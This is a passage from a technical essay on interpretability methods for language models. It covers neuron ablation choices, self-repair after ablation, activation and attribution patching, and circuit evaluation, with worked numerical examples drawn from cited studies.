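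Whether one can ignore weak activations depends on how they add up. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons and removed 3,776. Suppose each kept neuron contributes a vector of length 1 and each removed neuron a vector of length 1/20. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows roughly as the square root of their number, so the strong ones sum to about 18 and the weak ones to about 3. If the weak ones all pointed the same way, they would sum to about 189. The small rise in loss suggests that real weak contributions are mostly closer to the first case, or that they have little effect on later layers. But that rise is an average over text, which can hide damage to a particular skill. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and the up-projection are both negative.

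*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* gives a more direct example, from grammar. The researchers took a small set of "Wasserstein neurons", which stand out by the shape of their activation distributions, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. Perplexity rose substantially, and performance on two grammar benchmarks fell sharply. Doing the same to many more of the other neurons, enough to raise perplexity by the same amount, left grammar largely intact and did more harm on tests of other abilities. A researcher who described the Wasserstein neurons from their strongest positive activations would have missed how their negative pre-activations contribute to grammar.

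## What removing a neuron shows

The grammar experiment was a partial ablation. Its result was informative only because the researchers also damaged other neurons for comparison. Otherwise, they would have shown that damaging part of a language model makes it worse, which was already clear.

### The choices in an ablation

To measure the effect of ablating one neuron, a researcher runs each prompt with and without replacing the neuron's activation and averages the change in the output. The researcher has to choose the replacement value, the token positions, the prompts, the output measure, and other neurons for comparison.

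It matters at which tokens a neuron's activation is replaced, because attention heads carry what the neuron writes at one token to later tokens. Replacing the activation at every token measures the neuron's whole effect on the prediction, while replacing it at a single token measures how much the neuron contributes there. Li and Janson don't replace the activation at the first position, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. Attention heads may read from that position when nothing in the text gives a strong signal, so changing it would disrupt the heads without removing any information about the text.

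The choice of prompts can hide an effect. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and removing it lowers the correct logit by 0.5 on those tokens. The average effect over ordinary text is only 0.005, which is easy to miss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had this problem with attention heads, so they measured each head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most directly to the correct answer. Their results therefore describe each head where it is most useful and shouldn't be taken as typical.

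Whether a neuron appears to help can depend on how the output is measured. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that ablating some neurons raised the average logit difference in an addition task but lowered accuracy, perhaps because the ablation boosted the answer strongly on some prompts and not on others. For example, if the logit difference rises by 3 on one prompt and falls from 0.5 to −0.5 on another, the average rises by 1 but the model gets one of the two answers wrong. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with those of the original model rather than with the right answers. If ablating a neuron corrected many predictions and made equally many wrong, accuracy would not change, although the model clearly uses the neuron.

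Removing random neurons shows how much damage any removal of the same size would do. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which argues that a handful of neurons can cripple a model, masked 10, 100 or even 1,000 random neurons in the up-projection, and the models stayed stable. Ideally, the random neurons come from the same layers as the neurons being tested and have activations and output vectors of similar size, because a neuron that writes a longer vector will disturb the residual stream more, whatever its function.

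### Which value to put in

Take two neurons. One outputs 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest. The other outputs 3 on 90% of tokens and 5 on the rest. The five main methods replace their activations with these values:

| Method | Neuron that outputs 0 or 10 | Neuron that outputs 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 3.2 |
| Resample | 0 or, one time in ten, 10 | 3 or, one time in ten, 5 |
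| Peak | 0 | 3 |
| Optimal | the constant that harms predictions least | the constant that harms predictions least |

Zero is a normal output for the first of these neurons, but the second only ever outputs 3 or 5. Later layers have never received a zero from the second neuron, so zeroing it can do damage that has nothing to do with the difference between 3 and 5.

Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. To find that value, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the bin with the most activations. They reason that a neuron has a resting level and departs from it when it detects something. Replacing the activation with any constant removes the information about what the neuron detected, but a constant far from the resting level also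 adds noise to the residual stream.

The test used the numbers that attention heads gather before writing to the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and removed them at random in large batches. Replacing half of them lowered Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Resampling left accuracy at 27% or less, but the replacements came from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, so the comparison is unfair to resampling as most researchers use it. In an image model, peak, mean and zero did about equally well. The advantage of peak values is therefore modest, and it might disappear for a single neuron.

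Optimal ablation has a stronger theoretical basis. Li and Janson define the replacement as

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of loss(output with the component set to a, original output)

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proves that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than a*, the constant that minimizes average loss. Let g(a) be the average loss with the component set to a, so that g(a*) is the smallest value of g. Zero ablation has a loss of g(0), and mean ablation has a loss of g at the mean. Resampling draws a at random, so its loss is an average of values of g. None of these losses can be lower than g(a*). Since none of the replacements carries information about the prompt, any loss beyond g(a*) must come from spoofing, the insertion of wrong information.

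Receiving wrong information can raise a model's loss far more than losing information. Li and Janson imagine a model that chooses between two answers and relies entirely on one component. If the model only lost the component's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If it receives the component's value from an input with the other answer, it gives the right answer a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

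Real models are less extreme, but spoofing still causes most of the damage. Li and Janson ablated all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the task of choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They also compared each method with patches from prompts that differed only in the names, which should cause little spoofing. Optimal ablation gave the ranking of components closest to the one from those patches, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

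These results concern heads and whole blocks, but the method should be easier to apply to a neuron, since a* is then one number rather than a long vector. If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, a* is the mean activation, so mean ablation may be good enough for neurons close to the output. Li and Janson accept that their constant could activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use, but think this unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, later components readily compensate for a missing one, which makes this argument less reassuring.

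Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how arbitrary the usual values can be. They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the asserted fact, and recorded neurons' activations on both. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3, which pushes it further toward "false" than the false statement does, even if the experimenter only means to remove the neuron. Mean ablation is neutral on average but not for each pair. If a pair's activations are 3.6 and 3.4 and the overall mean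 is 3, the dose is −5. The same procedure therefore gives different prompts different doses, which the experimenter does not choose.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

Researchers who studied image networks had an earlier dispute about whether the neurons that look most meaningful are the ones that matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored how far each unit prefers one class of image:

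selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class, and μ_rest is its mean over the other classes. A unit that is active on only one class has a selectivity of 1. The researchers ablated units and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell, so an easily noticed "cat neuron" might be no more important than its neighbours.

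The replies were about the measure, because overall accuracy barely changes when a network loses a unit that matters for only a few classes. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit cuts accuracy on only one class, from 80% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured each class separately and found that removing a single unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Selective units can therefore be important for the classes they select, as a description like "cat neuron" suggests.

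McGrath and colleagues later raised a different problem for the 2018 experiments. If networks compensate for lost components, and compensate most for important ones, a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a unit was unimportant, no matter which classes one measures.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Removing a part can have a clear, specific effect and still mislead researchers about what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. In a simulation, they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing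 some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors in this last group carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to depend on, but a researcher who didn't know the chip's design might conclude that they were specific to that game.

The microprocessor poses a problem for double dissociation, a traditional defence of lesion studies. The defence holds that if damage to one brain area impairs only reading, and damage to another impairs only face recognition, the two abilities probably rely on different machinery. But in the microprocessor, one transistor can be essential only to Donkey Kong and another only to Space Invaders, even though neither game has hardware of its own.

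A more promising reply is that the games were the wrong tests. If Jonas and Kording had tested single instructions, such as adding or comparing two numbers, removing part of the adder would have broken the instructions that add and spared many others, which would have pointed to the right function. For a language model, choosing between "are" and "is" after a plural subject is more like an instruction, while a benchmark of exam questions is more like a game. This reply has a limit, because a researcher has to know roughly what a component does before choosing a test that suits it, though dissection can supply that first guess.

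### How networks compensate for a missing part

About 44% of the chip's transistors were indispensable, whereas language models stayed stable after 1,000 random neurons were removed. Many of those neurons probably did little on the test text, but models also compensate for the loss of parts that were doing something.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention and MLP layers from a 7-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on 15 other prompts. They then measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed. On one prompt, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When they removed a middle layer,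 these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. That figure excludes any help from the final normalisation, because they held its scale fixed.

Some researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would make robustness useful.

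Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair when removed, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

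Part of the repair came from arithmetic. The final normalisation divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to some smaller S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss, more than a third, without any response from later components. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, S fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct logit even where that head had contributed positively to it.

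Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's contribution at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the repair in one place and as a share of the head's direct contribution in another, which are different quantities. They also limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they call the result directional rather than precise. Their work suggests that normalisation matters, but the exact figure is unreliable.

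Individual neurons accounted for much of the remaining compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. In Pythia-160M, most such neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

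### Repair as the release of opposition

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this repair is a side effect of components that oppose each other all the time. It found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output even when nothing has been removed. In five of seven model families, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When one layer's output was made stronger or weaker, the next layer's correction changed to match. If a layer normally cancels a fifth of what arrives from the layer before, removing the source also removes the cancellation, and the model appears to have repaired itself. The effect was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, but GPT-2 also repairs itself, so the effect can't explain all repair.

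The amount of repair may also shrink as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed attention heads that retrieve the right name in sentences about two people. They split the outcome into

harm = lost contribution − released suppression − backup − normalisation

Released suppression comes from heads that normally suppress the retrieved name and do so less after the removal. Backup is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. In Pythia-410M, removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution raised the margin by about 0.05 logits, so the model more than compensated for the loss. In Pythia-12B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, the same removal lowered the margin by about 0.38 logits. The smaller model had much more suppression to release. This is one narrow task, and the trend could differ for other abilities, but it is a reason not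 to assume that GPT-2's repair figures apply to larger models.

All of these studies removed heads or layers. Ahmad and colleagues changed individual neurons, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers gave the core neurons different doses and measured how much 81 later units (mostly neurons and parts of attention heads) contributed to the verdict each time. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

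contribution = own + γ × λ

Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" for a unit with a negative γ, which works against the core neuron. Of the 81 units, 52 were counterweights, 16 worked with the core neuron and 13 showed no reliable slope. One counterweight in Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an output vector that suppresses words such as "lie" and "lying". It slightly opposed the correct verdict in the intact model but supported it once the core neuron's signal was reversed strongly enough. Lines fitted to three doses predicted a unit's responses at other doses between −1 and +1 with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. There was no sign of a switch that turns on when the core neuron fails.

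Counterweights also tended to be stronger when their input weights more closely matched the core neuron's output vector (rank correlation 0.73). Weights can therefore help predict which later neurons will respond to an ablation, but this measure doesn't give the direction of the response.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda did. The two findings are compatible because swapping a neuron between its values for true and false doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, while removing an attention head usually does.

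They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, the release of opposition that was already there. This goes further than the present evidence supports. They studied one task and picked units whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 could be different elsewhere. When they turned to the name task in GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads they could test did not fit the account. But the account does explain why the helpers in Rushing and Nanda's experiments were so often neurons that had been suppressing the right answer.

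### Removing neurons from medical models

A study from November 2026 shows how these issues arise in practice. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked for neurons that matter to models trained to answer medical questions. They first altered each neuron's output vector by replacing the size of every entry with the average size and keeping the signs. The vector (4, −1, 1) would become (2, −2, 2). This leaves the neuron in place but removes its fine tuning. The score is

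EMS = average of (margin before − margin after)

The margin is the correct option's logit minus the logit of the wrong option that ranked highest in the unmodified model. The researchers keep that wrong option fixed even if another one overtakes it, so a positive score can understate how much the correct option's actual lead has shrunk.

A neuron counted as an anchor if its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was more than two standard deviations above the average for random neurons. Six specially trained models had between 38 and 66 anchors each. Some of these will have passed by chance. One model had 512 candidates at the last stage, and about 2.3% of useless candidates would pass by chance, so up to 12 of its 66 anchors may be false positives.

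The researchers then ablated all of a model's anchors at once, setting each to its mean. Accuracy on MedQA fell in every model, by 6 to 28 points, with the largest drop from 71.3% to 42.9%. They note that they did not ablate random sets of neurons for comparison. Their random baseline covers only the altered output vectors, one neuron at a time, and it doesn't match the anchors for layer or weight size. The results therefore don't show how much ablating 64 random neurons with similarly large outputs would have reduced accuracy.

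Other evidence makes it unlikely that ablating random neurons would have done as much damage. The same ablations changed accuracy on two other medical benchmarks by at most 5 points, and usually by less than 2, whereas general damage to the model should have lowered accuracy on all three. This only partly substitutes for the missing control, because the model may answer MedQA questions by narrower margins, so that any disturbance could change its answers. Restoring the anchors' original activations brought accuracy back exactly, but this was guaranteed because it undoes the only change, and the researchers rightly don't treat it as evidence.

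They also altered the output vectors of growing groups of anchors, starting with the highest-scoring. In the model MedGemma, altering the top anchor lowered the margin by 0.036, and altering the top 32 lowered it by 1.690, 47 times as much. This suggests that some anchors compensate for one another, so altering one matters more when others are altered too. In AlphaMed-8B, altering the top anchor lowered the margin by 0.763, and altering the top 32 lowered it by 3.198, only about four times as much.

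### Interpreting large, null and joint effects

If removing a neuron has a much larger effect than removing matched random neurons, and the replacement value is one the neuron often takes, the output on the tested prompts depends on the neuron's activation. This doesn't show what the neuron computes. A neuron whose removal ruins medical answers might detect a disease, or it might track which letter goes with which answer option. If the effect appears only with zero ablation, the researcher should first suspect that it comes from using zero as the replacement value.

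A null effect supports much less. The neuron may be idle, its activation may already have been close to the replacement value, or the prompts may not have required it. Later components may also have compensated for the loss. A researcher can test for this by repeating the ablation while holding the components that responded at their original values. Gupta and colleagues did this with attention heads in Pythia-12B. The harm from ablation rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits when they held the backup heads fixed, and to 1.02 when they also held the suppressing heads fixed. If removing a neuron still has no effect under those conditions, on prompts where it is strongly active, there is good evidence that the neuron is unnecessary for those prompts.

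Ablating several neurons together can reveal ones that compensate for each other, and an effect larger than the sum of the single effects is good evidence that they interact. Joint ablation can't show how much each neuron contributes, and a group found this way may include neurons that contribute nothing. Ablating a larger group also pushes the network further from any state it reached in training, so the random sets of neurons used for comparison must match the group in size.

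## What copying an activation from another input shows

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a second prompt, which the researcher has chosen to differ from the first in one respect. For the imaginary verb neuron, the procedure is:

1. Build a pair of prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "The parents" and "The parent", whose right continuations are "are" and "is".
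2. Run the model on both prompts and store the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Run "The parent" again, but replace the neuron's activation at the last token with the one from "The parents".
4. Let everything downstream recompute.
5. Compare the margin with the margins of the two ordinary runs.

The usual score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

restored share = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

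Suppose the margin of "are" over "is" is 3 on "The parents" and −2 on "The parent", and the patch raises the −2 to −1. The patch has closed 1 of the 5-point gap, so the restored share is 0.2. The researcher then averages over many pairs. Swapping the roles of the two prompts in steps 3 to 5 measures damage instead of restoration.

### How the pair of prompts fixes the question

These two prompts differ only in grammatical number, so patching can find only neurons whose activations change with number. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, as neuron C did in the four-neuron network. If that neuron is active because a verb should come next, finding it would require a different pair, in which only one prompt should be followed by a verb.

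In 2023 researchers did not agree on how to build the pair of inputs or score the result. Zhang and Nanda compared the common choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), using models with up to 6 billion parameters. They patched attention heads and MLP layers, but anyone who patches neurons faces the same choices.

The result depends partly on which word is changed between the two inputs. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the right answer is "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching missed most of the three heads that write the answer directly to the output. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that patching with the first pair of inputs traces which name is the answer or where that name appears, while patching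 with the second finds where the model handles the names themselves.

The experimenter must also choose how to corrupt the prompt. Some earlier work added random noise to the embeddings of a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower", and other work replaced the phrase with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16. With swapping, the peak was only a half to a fifth as high and hardly stood out. Noise produces embeddings that did not occur in training, which seems to disrupt more than the experimenter intends. On the name task, the heads that copy the answer normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention. After swapping, they worked as before with the two names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads closed the whole gap in the swapped prompts but only about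 half of it in the noisy ones.

The result also depends on how the output is measured. In the swapped prompts, the right name had a probability of only about 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than about 3 percentage points. As a result, measuring probability revealed only one of the two heads that make the right name less likely, while measuring the margin, which has no such floor, revealed both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words and measuring the margin.

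### Ranking neurons with a gradient

Each patch needs its own run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. They study a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

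estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this one) × slope

The slope is how fast the margin changes as the neuron's activation moves away from its current value. Multiplying the change in activation by the slope assumes that the margin keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new value.

Neuron A in the four-neuron network violates that assumption. At x = 1, B's input is exactly 0, where standard software takes ReLU's slope to be 0. The slope for A is therefore 3, and the estimated effect of copying in A = 0 is −3. The true effect is zero, because the patch switches B on. Researchers can easily correct false positives like this by actually patching the top few hundred candidates and dropping those that have no effect.

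A neuron that the estimate wrongly ranks near the bottom is harder to recover, because nobody will patch it. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes. A component may be in a flat region, where a tiny change has no effect but a full-sized patch would have a large one. This mainly affects the parts of attention heads that determine where they attend. The other cause, cancellation, affects neurons. If a neuron's direct effect is −3.0 and its indirect effect is +2.5, the total is −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect as +2.99, the estimated total shrinks to −0.01 and the neuron falls near the bottom of the ranking.

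Researchers looked in Pythia-12B for neurons that gradient-based estimates of patching miss because opposing effects cancel. They used one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. Of the three neurons with the worst errors that their correction fixed, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The correction blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so two opposing effects rarely cancel every time. Researchers can also patch random subsets of the neurons they did not select, which puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

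The estimate is also better at ranking neurons than at predicting the size of their effects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post about neurons in Gemma-2-2B, reports that the estimate picks good candidates but overpredicts the effects of larger changes.

Attribution patching has made it practical to study neurons in much larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used it on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Then, while the model worked on a problem from a different task, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from an altered version of that problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, such as grammar or reasoning about physical objects, and by 2.5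 points when they did not. The second figure is a good control because the neurons involved were selected in the same way. But 0.1% of the neurons in a model this size is probably a thousand or more, so the result shows little about any one of them.

### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons are enough for a model to choose between verbs such as "are" and "is". Earlier comparisons had made neurons look like poor building blocks for circuits, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of neurons. That output, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' activations, Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

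They scored components on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested these on 40 new pairs. To test a circuit, they replaced every component outside it with its mean activation. Two measures then compare margins:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with nothing) / (full margin − margin with nothing)

completeness = (margin with the circuit removed − margin with nothing) / (full margin − margin with nothing)

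"Nothing" means that every component is at its mean. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is confusing, because a lower number means a more complete circuit.)

The four-neuron network shows why faithfulness and completeness are both necessary, since completeness can expose a backup that faithfulness misses. At x = 1 the full margin is 5, and with every neuron at its mean it is 3.5. A circuit containing only A gives a margin of 5, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. But setting only A to its mean of 0.5 switches B on and the margin stays at 5, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible score. Adding B to the circuit lowers completeness to 0.

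The method for scoring neurons also affects the size of the circuit. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points between the two activations instead of using the slope at one end. Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed the gap with a single backward pass. It computes slopes as if the normalisation scale, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside each gate were fixed numbers. Where two quantities multiply, as in a gated neuron, it halves the slope, because otherwise each factor would get full credit for the product. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, and the tests use the original model.

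With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them on single sentences, which matters because most real behaviour doesn't come in contrasting pairs. The near-perfect completeness score is good evidence that no neurons outside the circuit could take over the task, at least when everything in the circuit is set to its mean. But the circuit only has to pick the right verb form, and the attention heads kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

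### From Dallas to Austin

In their second experiment, Arora and colleagues predicted how the answer should change. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer that one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those earlier work had found among learned features in another model.

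The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. This is more informative than just any wrong answer, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to leave the model naming capitals. The evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and the multiplier separately for each group. The model may also never produce an activation at −4 times its normal value.

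Arora and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing one neuron across all 50 questions. The neuron is in layer 23 and belongs to the "say a capital" group. Multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer as expected. The two results do not conflict, because Huang and colleagues chose neurons by their descriptions and copied activations, while Arora and colleagues chose this neuron by its estimated effect on the output and scaled its activation.

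### The Lion King neurons

In the best known demonstration of this kind, from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". With 18 "Lion King" neurons removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, calls this a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control, but points out that it does not show whether four of the neurons, or four others, would have had the same effect. Cammarata does not explain why the group has 18 neurons or what value replaced their activations.

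Yavuz could not fit the 32-billion-parameter model into memory, so he ran similar experiments on smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. He intervened only at the last token of each prompt.

In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones from the same layers barely changed it. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. These ablation results are good by the usual standards, but replacing the same activations with their values from other capital questions did not change the margin, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its answer. The activations hardly varied between questions. Their typical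 deviation was 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53.

These neurons behave like neuron C in the four-neuron network, whose constant output makes zeroing it look important. The model's answer depends on their output, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris or about which option is correct. The comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this, because it shows only that the selected neurons matter more than most. The success on new questions couldn't reveal it either, since a constant signal transfers to any question in the same format. The selection method may partly explain the result. It estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope, which favours neurons with large activations whether or not those activations vary.

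### Shifting an answer to the intermediate step

For his second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B gave nearly all the separate facts correctly but combined them correctly in only about half of the questions, which left 10 or 11 per model. For each one, he copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

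| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Margin came to favour the intermediate step | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer began with the intermediate step | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Same, with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest group that reversed the margin | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Questions where two groups with no shared neuron each did so | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

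With its 12 neurons patched, Qwen answered "Simba" instead of "Scar", "France" instead of "Paris" and "Kenya" instead of "Africa". Patching typically raised the logit of the intermediate step by 4.1 and lowered that of the answer by 3.7, so it did more than suppress the right answer. The groups of neurons were also specific to their questions. Patching a group had nearly the same effects when its question was rephrased, but typically lowered the margin by only 9–18% on other questions.

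The neurons' role in the original run is less clear. At the end of the simpler question the model is about to output "Simba", so copying activations from that point may only insert that answer, which wouldn't show that the same neurons held "Simba" while the model was computing "Scar". Yavuz also patched in activations from unrelated two-step questions, and these removed 85–92% of the margin in a typical case. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying the intermediate one, and he does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate step.

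Simple addition of effects would produce many of the groups with no shared neuron, even without several mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2, any three neurons reverse it, and the 12 contain four separate sets of three. If the margin is 8, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. The data fit this pattern, with separate groups in 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is uncertain. The effects did mostly add up, although a group's effect was on average about 80% of the sum of its members' single effects.

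These results come from at most 11 questions per model, in small models, with one random group for each question. Rounding errors of up to half a logit could hide small interactions. Yavuz identified the separate groups by their margins alone, though on the Lion King question he also had Qwen generate its answer under four different patches of four neurons each. Every patch produced "Simba", but all four groups contained the same two neurons. He also ranked neurons mainly by their separate effects, so he may have missed some that matter only in combination. His results provide no evidence about the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B, but they show which further tests that demonstration needs.

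### Whether a circuit is unique

Some researchers think the difficulty goes beyond any particular group of neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of this network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each part could be interpreted as several different arrangements of logic gates. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. More than one algorithm scored perfectly on a test based on copying activations, and each could be matched to several sets of neurons.

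Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a similar case for language models. They searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing connections from an earlier one. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, answered every question correctly but shared only 96 connections. Eight other benchmark tasks gave similar results. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to implement a task, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism. They distinguish these alternative circuits from self-repair because they think all of them are active when the model runs normally.

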